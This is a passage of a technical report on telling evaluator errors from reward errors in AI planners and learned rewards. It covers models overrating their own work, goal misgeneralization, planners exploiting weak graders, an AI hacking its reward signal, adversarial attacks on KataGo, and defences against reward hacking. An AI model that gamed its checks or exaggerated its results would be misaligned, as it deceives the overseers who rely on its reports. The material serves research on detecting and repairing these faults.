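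Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The tasks came from a collection introduced in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. This comparison is a case of the reference-plan test, with the model's output as A and the human's as B. The model ranks A first and the graders rank B first, so if the graders are right, the model's judgement is at fault.

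A model with this fault won't improve its work much by writing more drafts, or even by looking at a good example, because it will still choose the wrong version. The models also tended to rely on their first attempts, so they probably made search errors too. A team that fixed only the search errors, by requiring ten drafts, might gain less than it hoped.

A model could prefer its own work to a human's even without favouritism, because the imperfect judgement it uses to compare them has already shaped its own work but not the human's. Suppose a model picks the draft it scores highest out of ten, with quality and error distributed as in the earlier selection example. On average, its choice has a quality of 1.09 and a score of 2.18. If the human's work has a quality of 1.5, the model will prefer its own about 70% of the time, even if it doesn't know who wrote which. Choosing among drafts can't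 explain much in Epoch's case if the models kept their first attempts, but the same preferences also shape a single draft as the model writes it.

Engineers can separate these explanations by having the model compare the human's work with work of equal quality by other models. If it ranks the other models' work above the human's as often as it does its own, the preference is probably for a style that models share. If the preference is limited to its own output, engineers can reword that output and see whether the preference disappears.

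Models also overrate their results in research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, but according to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise". If the agents reported the best of many experiments, part of the exaggeration may come from the optimizer's curse. Rerunning the chosen method on fresh data would show how much of it does.

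Judging a proposal is harder than judging a result, because no result exists yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by a language model. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only pairs on which the researchers felt strongly confident. Human researchers agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

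With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model was clearly worse than the researchers and possibly no better than chance.

The labels in TASTE record which proposals researchers prefer, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth the effort. If the labels are R, then U is the usefulness of the research. A model that disagrees with the labels could in principle be right about U, but that seems unlikely, because a model with good judgement should still agree with experienced researchers much more often than chance.

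Models do much better when they can see results as they go. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models designed experiments, a separate agent ran them, and the models used the results to plan the next round. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (interval 1.15 to 4.37). A planner in this position can do well with a mediocre evaluator, because each experiment replaces a forecast with a measurement, much as deeper search in Atari replaced estimates with real rewards. A model can therefore perform well on TasteVal and still show poor judgement on TASTE.

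Studies outside AI safety show a similar division. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches and expected success. A good proposal can also score low in this comparison because nobody happened to pursue the idea, so a low score may reflect a fault in the standard as well as in the model.

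## Cases where the two errors mix

Under the tests so far, the evaluator is at fault when its score V differs from the return R, and the reward is at fault when R differs from the intended worth U. In some systems, though, the planner makes better decisions when it maximizes something other than what the designers reward, or the reward itself includes someone's forecast. It is then hard to say which of the two is wrong, but engineers can usually still measure something useful.

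### When the designers' own reward is a poor guide

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) showed that a planner with limited abilities can earn much more of its designers' reward by maximizing a different reward when it plans.

The task is a small foraging game. A bird moves around a 3×3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of a different corridor. The external reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise. The designers care only about worms, so R and U are the same.

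The planner looks d steps ahead, adds up the reward it expects, and takes the best action, choosing at random between ties. If the worm is out of range, every plan scores zero and the bird wanders. The researchers therefore gave the planner an internal reward with a second term:

a · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b · (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state, so the second term favours actions it hasn't taken recently. For each depth, the researchers tried many pairs of weights in simulation and kept the pair that led to the most worms.

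The internal reward did at least as well as the designers' reward at every depth from 0 to 9. In some cases it improved performance as much as two extra steps of lookahead. It made no difference at depth 0, where the planner acts at random whatever its reward, or from depth 8 onwards, where the planner can always plan far enough ahead to reach the worm.

The second experiment put no limit on how far ahead the planner could look, but the bird could see the worm only when standing on it.

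| Planner | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Designers' reward | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| No limits (remembers where it has looked) | 0.1153 | 23,100 |

The planner with the designers' reward did far worse than chance, probably because after its first meal, its model predicts worms only where it found the first one. It keeps going back there, but the next worm is always somewhere else. The best internal reward weighted the second term nearly seven times as heavily as eating, which led the bird around the other corridors.

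Suppose a bird is searching corridors for a worm, and its internal reward gives points for entering corridors it hasn't visited lately, even if they turn out to be empty. These scores differ greatly from the external reward, which counts worms, but they rank the bird's options better than the worm count does, because those corridors are more likely to contain the worm. Engineers should therefore judge an evaluator by the decisions it produces, not by whether its scores equal the reward.

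Sorg and colleagues found the same with a faulty world model. In another maze, the bird's location sensor couldn't distinguish between two squares in a dark room. With the designers' reward, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. With an internal reward that penalized places where the model had recently been wrong, the bird took the longer route around the room. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 under the designers' reward and 0.0903 for the best route that avoids the room.

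Engineers can test whether a mismatch helps by running the planner with each score, at the search budget it will really use, and comparing the external reward it earns. They should repeat the comparison whenever the budget or the world model changes. A bonus that helps a planner with a search depth of 3 could make one with a depth of 8 explore when it could simply fetch the worm. Similarly, the Sokoban network's insensitivity to path length is harmless only while its paths grow one square at a time.

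### Feedback that rewards means as if they were ends

Designers often can't write a reward by hand, so they train a model to infer one from people's choices. But people choose partly by what they expect to happen later. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She might make this choice because she likes the taste of vegetables, or she might dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

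In the terms of reinforcement learning, the second Alice's choice reflects the value of eating vegetables, and the assistant may mistake it for a reward. Marklund and colleagues show how costly this can be with an example that has only three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with probability ε at each step.
- In the intermediate state, the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move on.
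- In the goal state, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

Suppose M = 20 and ε = 0.01. The intermediate state has a true reward of −1, but its value is about 18.6 higher than the common state's because the goal is one step away. Now suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state +1 instead and is correct for the other two states.

| Behaviour | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
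|---|---|---|
| Staying in the intermediate state | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Going to the goal as often as possible | 0.21 | 0.19 |

An agent that maximizes the learned reward stops one step short of the goal and stays there. Its true average is −1, the worst possible. With these numbers, the same thing happens whenever the learned reward for the intermediate state is above about 0.2, and a mix of 93% true reward and 7% value is enough to exceed that. The paper proves that for any share of value, however small, the result is equally bad if M is large enough and ε small enough.

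The usual way of learning rewards can easily produce this mixture. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and the learning method assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. If they also count the value of the position where each clip ends, that value becomes part of the learned reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons between single steps, where both steps in each pair start from the same state, the learned reward becomes the value function plus a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

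In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to cross a ladder on its way to a key. One agent, trained with a reward learned from human feedback, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Similarly, a hypothetical AI therapist whose reward favours having patients resist a compulsion for one minute could repeat that exercise forever, because a cured patient would stop coming.

As before, the type of error depends on the score's role. The faulty score trains the agent, so this is a reward error. But the same numbers would make an excellent evaluator. In the three-state example, the goal's value exceeds the common state's by about 19.8, and the intermediate state's exceeds it by 18.6, so a planner that uses these values to choose its next state moves on to the goal. The people giving feedback judged the situation correctly, but the training method treated their judgements as rewards when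 it should have treated them as values.

Rewarding the agent with advantages instead would be safe, at least in principle. An action's advantage is its value minus that of the best available action, so the best action has an advantage of 0. Staying in the intermediate state has an advantage of about −1.2, so an agent rewarded with exact advantages would move on. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and others showed in 2024 that exact advantages preserve the best behaviour, but that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated them.

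The severe result depends on a task in which the agent can't return often to high-reward states but can easily remain in a state with high value and low reward. The theorem covers only the three-state example, though the researchers expect the problem to be much more general. Engineers can check for it before training by finding states where the agent could linger and comparing the learned rewards for lingering and for finishing the task repeatedly. If lingering earns more and the designers wouldn't want the agent to linger, the reward is wrong.

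### Evaluators that inherit a flaw

An evaluator that learns to predict a flawed reward will also learn the flaw. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives the example of human supervisors who regularly reward answers because of their own false beliefs. A system trained this way may learn to be as convincing as possible, because that earns more reward than telling the truth.

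Some invented scores show how this complicates the diagnosis.

| Answer | Evaluator | Old reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing but false | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Plain but true | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Under the old reward, the evaluator has no error, and the fault is entirely in the reward. Once the engineers correct the reward, the unchanged evaluator overrates the false answer by six points. This is now an evaluator error, and the planner will keep choosing the false answer until the engineers retrain the evaluator.

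The old reward is worth keeping after a corrected one replaces it, because the evaluator's scores can then be compared with both. If the scores match the old reward, the evaluator probably learned the flaw from it, and retraining on the corrected reward should help. If they match neither reward, the evaluator also has errors of its own.

The comparison between V and R reveals even less when one model does both jobs, as in AIRL-S.

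| Arrangement | Comparing V with R | Comparing R with U |
|---|---|---|
| A separate evaluator learns to predict the reward | Shows how well it predicts, flaws included | Shows reward errors, which the evaluator probably shares |
| One model scores finished plans in both roles | Shows nothing, because the scores are always equal | Shows all of the error in the scores |
| One model guides the search through partial plans and rewards finished ones | Shows whether early scores predict the final one | Shows errors in the final score |
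| The engineers correct the reward but keep the old evaluator | Shows large gaps where the evaluator inherited the flaw | Shows whether the correction worked |

Comparing V directly with U can detect a fault in all four arrangements but can't locate it. An independent measure of U is also more important when one model does both jobs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with what the system is optimizing.

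### The agent that ran past the coin

Sometimes the reward is right in every case, but the agent still learns to pursue something else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a failure in which an agent still acts capably under new conditions but earns little reward because it appears to be optimizing a different reward.

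Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

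The reward was not at fault, because running past the coin earns 0 and taking it earns 10, as the designers intended. The boat-racing agent's reward, in contrast, favoured the bad behaviour. Langosco and colleagues point out that a misbehaving agent earns a high reward when the reward is misspecified and a low one when its goal has misgeneralized.

The agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward and helped train the actor. The researchers tested the two separately and found that they had learned different things.

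One test compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference to them, even though the reward depended on it. A second test put the actor in levels with an end wall that the player could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent following the critic would have stopped there or come back. The actor kept going right, through the wall, in all 114 cases. The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic's estimate depended on the wall.

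The critic's error is well described as a miscalculation. Its output is supposed to estimate future reward, and the estimate is wrong in the new levels, so this is an evaluator error. It is harder to say whether the actor is miscalculating or pursuing a different goal. It outputs actions rather than estimates, and nobody showed that it compares options internally, so there may be no calculation in it to correct. Describing it as pursuing a goal is still useful if the description predicts what it will do next. The goal "move right" correctly predicted what happened at the wall, while the goal "reach the wall" did not.

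Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to tell a misplaced goal from incompetence. It compares how likely the observed path would be from an agent pursuing some reward with how likely it would be from a policy that isn't optimizing anything. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a reward, and 7% for an agent that got stuck. The method requires a list of possible rewards and their prior probabilities, which quickly becomes unmanageable in larger tasks.

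Searching further ahead might correct the critic's error if the search can reach the game's actual reward. Suppose a planner uses the critic with an exact copy of the game. The coin is four steps away, the critic scores nearby positions at about 6, and γ = 0.99. A planner that looks five steps ahead finds the coin's reward, which is 9.7 after discounting, compared with about 5.7 for running on, so it takes the coin. A planner that looks three steps ahead has only the critic's scores to compare, so it runs on. If the search has no access to the game's reward, the planner only detects the wall sooner by looking further ahead.

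The coin was visible on the screen all along, so more information at test time isn't enough by itself. The agent lacked experience that separated the coin from the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, reported that training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in new levels.

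The extra experience doesn't always need to include rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without reward information, using an algorithm designed to extend concepts to new cases, and learned to go for the coin. The new levels provided evidence that the coin and the end of the level could be in different places.

Another of the Langosco experiments resembles the confusion between means and ends, except that the agent introduced it. The agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests, never for collecting keys. In training, chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys, though it could use only half of them.

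CoinRun is a fairly clear case because the game's code gives a reward for every possible level. In other cases, the only record of the reward is often a set of human judgements about past behaviour. If people have penalized an assistant each time they caught it lying, the record fits both "don't lie" and "don't get caught". R has no recorded value for a lie that nobody noticed, so engineers have to get a human judgement of that lie before they can say whether the evaluator mispredicted the reward.

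### Two meanings of inner and outer alignment

AI safety researchers often describe these failures as problems of inner or outer alignment, but they define those terms differently. Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI systems that might work like brains, uses "outer alignment" to mean a match between the reward function and the designers' intentions, and "inner alignment" to mean a match between the learned value function's estimate for a plan and the reward the plan eventually earns. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), he treats goal misgeneralization as another name for inner alignment failure. Outer alignment failures in his sense are close to this report's reward errors, and inner alignment failures are close to its evaluator errors.

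The terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" come from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others that introduced mesa-optimizers, which are learned systems that are themselves optimizers. In that paper, a mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if its objective matches the one that developers trained it on. A value function can misjudge a position without having an objective of its own, so a misjudgement alone isn't an inner alignment failure in this sense. KataGo's misjudgement of rings of stones is therefore an inner alignment failure if we apply Byrnes's definition literally, but under the original definition it is one only if KataGo has learned a different objective from the one it was trained on.

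The human taste for sugar can be called an inner or an outer mismatch, depending on the analogy. Evolution selected for reproduction, but people's liking for sweet food no longer serves that end well. In the original usage, evolution is the training process and the person is the learned optimizer, so the mismatch is inner. Byrnes instead compares the genome to code written by a programmer, and innate drives to the reward function in that code. The taste for sugar is then part of the reward, so the mismatch is outer. Byrnes warns readers about the two usages, though he considers them more alike than different.

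Byrnes also describes a case in which correcting inner misalignment would make things worse. Suppose an AI system could hack into its own reward signal and set it to the maximum. A perfectly accurate value function would rate this plan very highly, and the system would carry it out. A value function that rated the plan low would be inaccurate, which is inner misalignment by definition. He prefers whichever estimate is closer to what the designers want. In the terms used here, a difference between V and R can be the only thing keeping V close to U.

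Alex Turner objects to the split more broadly in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He criticizes the strategy of writing a loss function (the score that training minimizes) that captures what we want, training an AI system on it, and making the system care only about optimizing it. He argues that developers need neither a score that is safe to optimize without limit nor a system devoted to that score. In his view, a loss function is a tool for shaping what a system learns, so it doesn't have to accurately describe what its designers want.

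For diagnosis, it is usually safer to avoid both terms and ask whether the training reward would have scored the bad behaviour highly. If so, the reward needs checking; otherwise, the problem is in what the system learned or how it searches. This test works for CoinRun and the boat race, and it doesn't require deciding whether the agent contains an optimizer. It doesn't work for the plan to hack the reward signal, because a high score there may only show that the system can tamper with the signal.

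### Plans that fool the evaluator

Turner's objection rests partly on an argument about planning. Suppose developers want a system that makes diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and a planner that searches for the plan with the highest grade. Some plans would get high grades because they would produce many diamonds, and others because they exploit a weakness in the grader, even though they would produce none. The planner selects plans only by grade, so it does not favor the first kind, and a more capable planner will be better at finding the second.

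This is the selection effect described earlier, except that a capable planner can study the grader for weaknesses instead of relying on luck.

Turner doesn't object to comparing plans. Someone who thinks of three holidays and books the most appealing one is using their judgement to get a good holiday, not searching for whatever description would excite them most. He would rather developers trained a system to pursue actual diamonds. Such a system could still make mistakes, but it would have a reason to avoid plans that it would wrongly rate highly, because those plans don't lead to diamonds.

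One reply is that the grader doesn't have to be weak. It could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the finished plan, and reject any plan that came from a search for flaws in the grader. It could also reject plans that would make the planner more capable without improving the grader. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a grader could keep up with a highly capable planner.

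Another reply is that training a system to pursue diamonds also needs accurate grading. If the trainers mistakenly reward the system for holding a picture of diamonds in front of a camera, it may learn to pursue pictures competently, and the result may be just as bad. Turner's side can answer that rewards have to be right only in the situations that come up during training, whereas a grader that a planner maximizes has to be right about every plan the planner might find. That is an advantage, but a limited one, because the agent in CoinRun learned to pursue the wrong thing even though the reward was right in every training level.

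Turner's argument applies equally whether the grader serves as the evaluator or as the reward, which is one reason he thinks the division into two problems is unhelpful.

The experiments described so far support the mechanism more than the conclusion that such planners are bound to fail. KataGo and the robots with faulty verifiers did better overall with more search, despite serious errors in their evaluators. But neither could study its own evaluator for weaknesses, as the systems that worry Turner could.

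Engineers can measure how vulnerable a planner is to its evaluator's errors. They can mix plans that the evaluator is known to overrate with ordinary candidates, and count how often the planner chooses an overrated one. They can then increase the search budget without adding any overrated plans, and check whether the planner starts to find new ones.

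## Choosing a repair and checking it

Once the tests have located the faults, engineers should make sure the reward is right before they improve the evaluator. If the reward favours the wrong plan, a better evaluator can do harm, as in the earlier three-plan example. Correcting the reward also changes what the evaluator has to predict, so a team that retrains the evaluator first may have to retrain it again. When the reward is known to be exact, as in Go, the team can start with the evaluator.

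| Diagnosis | Repairs to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator is wrong in positions that search reaches | Train it on those positions | The new evaluator leads the search to other unfamiliar positions |
| The evaluator's scores are noisy | Combine evaluators, lower uncertain scores, or search less | Shared errors remain, and good unfamiliar options lose out |
| The reward measures the wrong thing | Change what it measures, then retrain the evaluator | The new measure has faults of its own |
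| The reward came from poor feedback | Collect feedback on the outputs that optimization produces | People may judge persuasive outputs badly |
| Nobody can correct the reward in time | Limit how hard the planner or the training optimizes it | The system gives up some real improvement |
| The search misses good options | Search more widely or generate better candidates | A wider search finds more options that the scores overrate |

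The Atari agents that trained with search switched on are an example of the first repair. For a reward error, the coding benchmark with hidden tests suggests changing the measure to reward programs for passing tests that combine features, not only tests of each feature alone. A team shouldn't leave an evaluator weak to protect against a bad reward, because the next upgrade would remove the protection. A deliberate limit on optimization is easier to track.

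Combining evaluators reduces only the errors they don't share. In the earlier selection example, quality and error each had a variance of 1, and the best-scoring of 100 candidates had an average quality of 1.77. Suppose half of the error variance is shared by all evaluators. Averaging four evaluators then cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 and raises the winner's average quality to 1.97. Even an unlimited number of evaluators would raise it only to 2.05, compared with 2.51 for an exact evaluator.

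### Retraining Go programs against attacks

KataGo gives unusually clear evidence of how hard an evaluator error can be to repair, because its reward is exactly what its designers want. After the original attack, which relied on large rings of stones, Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied three defences and trained new adversaries against each (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's practice games started from handwritten ring positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program no longer lost to the original adversary, but it lost to new ones. One of them used a different trick, the "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The network even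 had an input that marked such moves as illegal.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It usually learned to beat that adversary more than 95% of the time, but it remained vulnerable to the next one.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players but still lost to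 ring attacks.

| Defended program | New adversary | Positions visited per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring adversary | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ninth adversary (ring) | 65,536 | 42% |
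| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained (ring) | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary. Searching even 64 positions per move is enough for superhuman play, so all of these KataGo settings were far above that level.

These win rates depend on the attacker as well as the defence. The May 2024 network had trained on more ring positions than the December 2023 network, including some from the new attacks. It still lost more often when searching 65,536 positions, because it faced a different adversary. Each win rate is therefore a lower bound on how exploitable the program is.

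Retraining allowed search to correct some errors that it previously couldn't. Before any retraining, KataGo lost most games even when it searched a million positions per move. After nine rounds, a separately trained adversary's win rate fell sharply as KataGo's search increased from 512 to 4,096 positions per move. But the ninth adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions, after training with only 26% as much computing power as the program it beat.

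The retrained programs seem to have learned about particular rings rather than rings in general. The adversaries varied the size and location of the ring and the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender. In the nine-round procedure, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues recommend faster ways of finding varied attacks. They also suggest training against a wider range of opponents, since programs may have this blind spot because they play only against themselves.

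Later Go programs haven't settled the matter. *ResTNet* (2024) combines a transformer with the older kind of network and significantly lowered an existing ring adversary's success rate from an average of 70.44%. This is encouraging, though known attacks are easier to defend against than new ones. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, its contributors were still training on blind spots during 2025. In July 2026, KataGo released its first official version to support transformer models, which are stronger than all its earlier models. Nobody seems to have published a test of these models against adversaries trained specifically to beat them, so it is unclear whether they still have the weakness.

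### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

When engineers can't retrain the evaluator, they can make the planner more cautious about using it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from each candidate's score if the candidate looks unlike ordinary answers. For an answer y, the adjusted score is

V(y) − λ·‖P(y) − T(y)‖²

V(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and T(y) is a list of numbers computed inside the reward model as it processes the answer. P is a smaller network trained to predict those numbers for typical answers. Its predictions are less accurate for unfamiliar answers, so its squared error measures unfamiliarity. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

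The researchers used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to write up to 512 candidate answers per question. They trained P only on answers to GSM8K questions, without needing to know which were correct, then tested the method on GSM8K and two harder problem sets. The table gives accuracy at the best number of candidates, then at 512.

| How the planner chose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
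| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone (most familiar answer) | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 points at 512 candidates. The gain was 3.3 points over the reward model alone at its best number of candidates, which is a fairer comparison. On the two harder sets, the planner did best when it picked the most familiar answer without using the reward model's score.

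The choice of P and T affects selection. The best accuracy on GSM8K at 512 candidates was 81.0% when T came from the reward model and 74.9% when it came from a random network. A larger P predicted the numbers more accurately but made selection slightly worse. According to Yu, Wu and Block, this was because it also predicted them too well for strange answers.

The penalty also lowers the scores of good answers that are unfamiliar. Suppose an ordinary answer has a score of 1.0 and an unfamiliarity of 0.2, while a better, more original answer has a score of 1.6 and an unfamiliarity of 1.5. With λ = 0.4, the adjusted scores are 0.92 and 1.00, so the planner picks the better answer. With λ = 0.8, they are 0.84 and 0.40, so it picks the ordinary one.

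In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. But the solution also lacked the required format for the final answer, which probably made it look unfamiliar. A correct solution with the same formatting fault might have fallen just as far. The accuracy figures already include any good answers lost this way, but they don't show how many there were. School mathematics seldom needs an unusual solution, so the penalty could reject many more good answers in fields that do, such as research or design. A team can measure this loss by counting the correct answers that the reward model would have chosen but the penalty rejected.

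### Relying less on the highest scores

Hedging reduces the planner's reliance on the score without trying to identify strange answers. The planner may draw fewer candidates, or choose among them at random with a preference for high scores, as in the soft selection tested on robots. Khalaf and colleagues provide a way to choose the setting. For best-of-N, they convert each score to a percentile u between 0 and 1, and write r(u) for the average true reward of answers at that percentile. The expected true reward is then

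E(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u)·N·u^(N−1) du

and their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the N at which it stops rising.

Suppose the true reward equals u for the lowest-scoring 95% of answers, and the top 5% are worthless answers that the scorer overrates. The formula becomes E(N) = N/(N + 1) · 0.95^(N+1).

| Candidates N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

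The planner should stop at four candidates. For soft selection, the algorithm adjusts how strongly it favours high scores until the covariance between score and true reward is zero among the selected answers. While the covariance is positive, favouring high scores more strongly still improves the result.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing the number of candidates at random, as one plus a Poisson variable. This closely approximates the best possible trade-off between a high score and a small change in the model's outputs, and it has only one setting to tune.

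In an artificial test, they took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the score misleading for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, well-tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger model that also supplied the true reward. When true reward rose and then fell, hedging kept it near its peak. When the score was misleading throughout, the best setting was to ignore the score.

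HedgeTune requires a sample of answers with known true rewards, so a team must get trusted grades at least once. The setting can also become too cautious if the scorer later improves. In the example above, if the new scorer had no errors, stopping at four candidates would earn 0.80, while generating 50 would earn 0.98. Hedging can also miss an unfamiliar answer that deserves its very high score, because the planner may stop before generating it or the random choice may pass over it.

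Caution and hedging can reduce the harm while a team continues the diagnosis, but neither identifies which score is bad. Tuning N against an answer key compensates for the verifier's errors but not for faults in the key. Tuning it against expert judgement compensates for both, but does not show how much each contributed.

### Rejecting experience that would teach the wrong behaviour

The methods above act when the planner chooses an option. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) present in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, acts earlier, when an agent learns from a reward that may be wrong. Besides a value function, the agent has a reward model, which predicts the reward for each step. When it has a new experience, it proceeds as follows:

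1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the agent learns from the experience as usual.
2. If not, it makes two copies of its networks and trains them equally long, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores both with its present reward model and value function.
4. It keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as high. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

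The score for n simulated steps has the same form as the Atari planner's, with predicted rewards in place of exact ones:

Ĝ = R̂₀ + γR̂₁ + … + γ^(n−1)·R̂_(n−1) + γⁿ·Q̂

Suppose this score, averaged over the simulations, is always within ε of the return under the intended reward. Each copy's score can be wrong by ε, so the comparison can be wrong by 2ε. The agent therefore rejects any experience that would lower its intended return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. Opryshko and colleagues split the error into two parts:

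ε ≤ ε_R·(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ·ε_Q

Here ε_R is the reward model's largest error on a single step and ε_Q is the value function's largest error. With ε_R = 0.05, ε_Q = 2 and γ = 0.95, the limit on ε is 1.95 for a one-step simulation and 1.21 for 30 steps, the length used in the small grid worlds. It never falls below 1.0, because longer simulations remove the value function's errors but leave the reward model's. The formula assumes that the simulation is accurate. Its two parts don't correspond to evaluator error and reward error as this report defines them, because both parts measure distance from the intended reward. Any flaw in the observed reward that the reward model has learned therefore counts towards ε_R.

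The researchers tested MCVL in four grid worlds and three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In one grid world, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points whenever the agent presses it, and pressing it repeatedly pushes the box down. An ordinary agent collected the points. The MCVL agent rejected those experiences and moved the box up. When the researchers moved the 5-point cell to a place where it didn't interfere with the task, the agent accepted all its experiences and learned the best behaviour.

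In one MuJoCo task, a robot arm could earn a bonus of 50 by holding its tip in a small hidden region instead of reaching for its target. In the other two MuJoCo tasks, simulated sensor faults rewarded a walking robot for hard contact with the ground and a running robot for keeping its front end low. Across all seven tasks, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. On the MuJoCo tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

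Much of the benefit may come simply from freezing the reward model after its initial training. When the researchers did this and accepted every experience, the agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The accept-or-reject step clearly mattered in a grid world where a supervisor was sometimes absent. The frozen reward model was inaccurate there, and the agent performed far worse without the step.

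MCVL needs initial data in which the agent doesn't exploit the faulty reward. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this data in versions without the exploit. For MuJoCo, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the faults. In the box task, 300 training steps on safe data protected every run, while an agent with no safe data behaved like an ordinary one. But safe data doesn't guarantee success. Detection became less consistent when the researchers increased the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten, which changed only the visuals.

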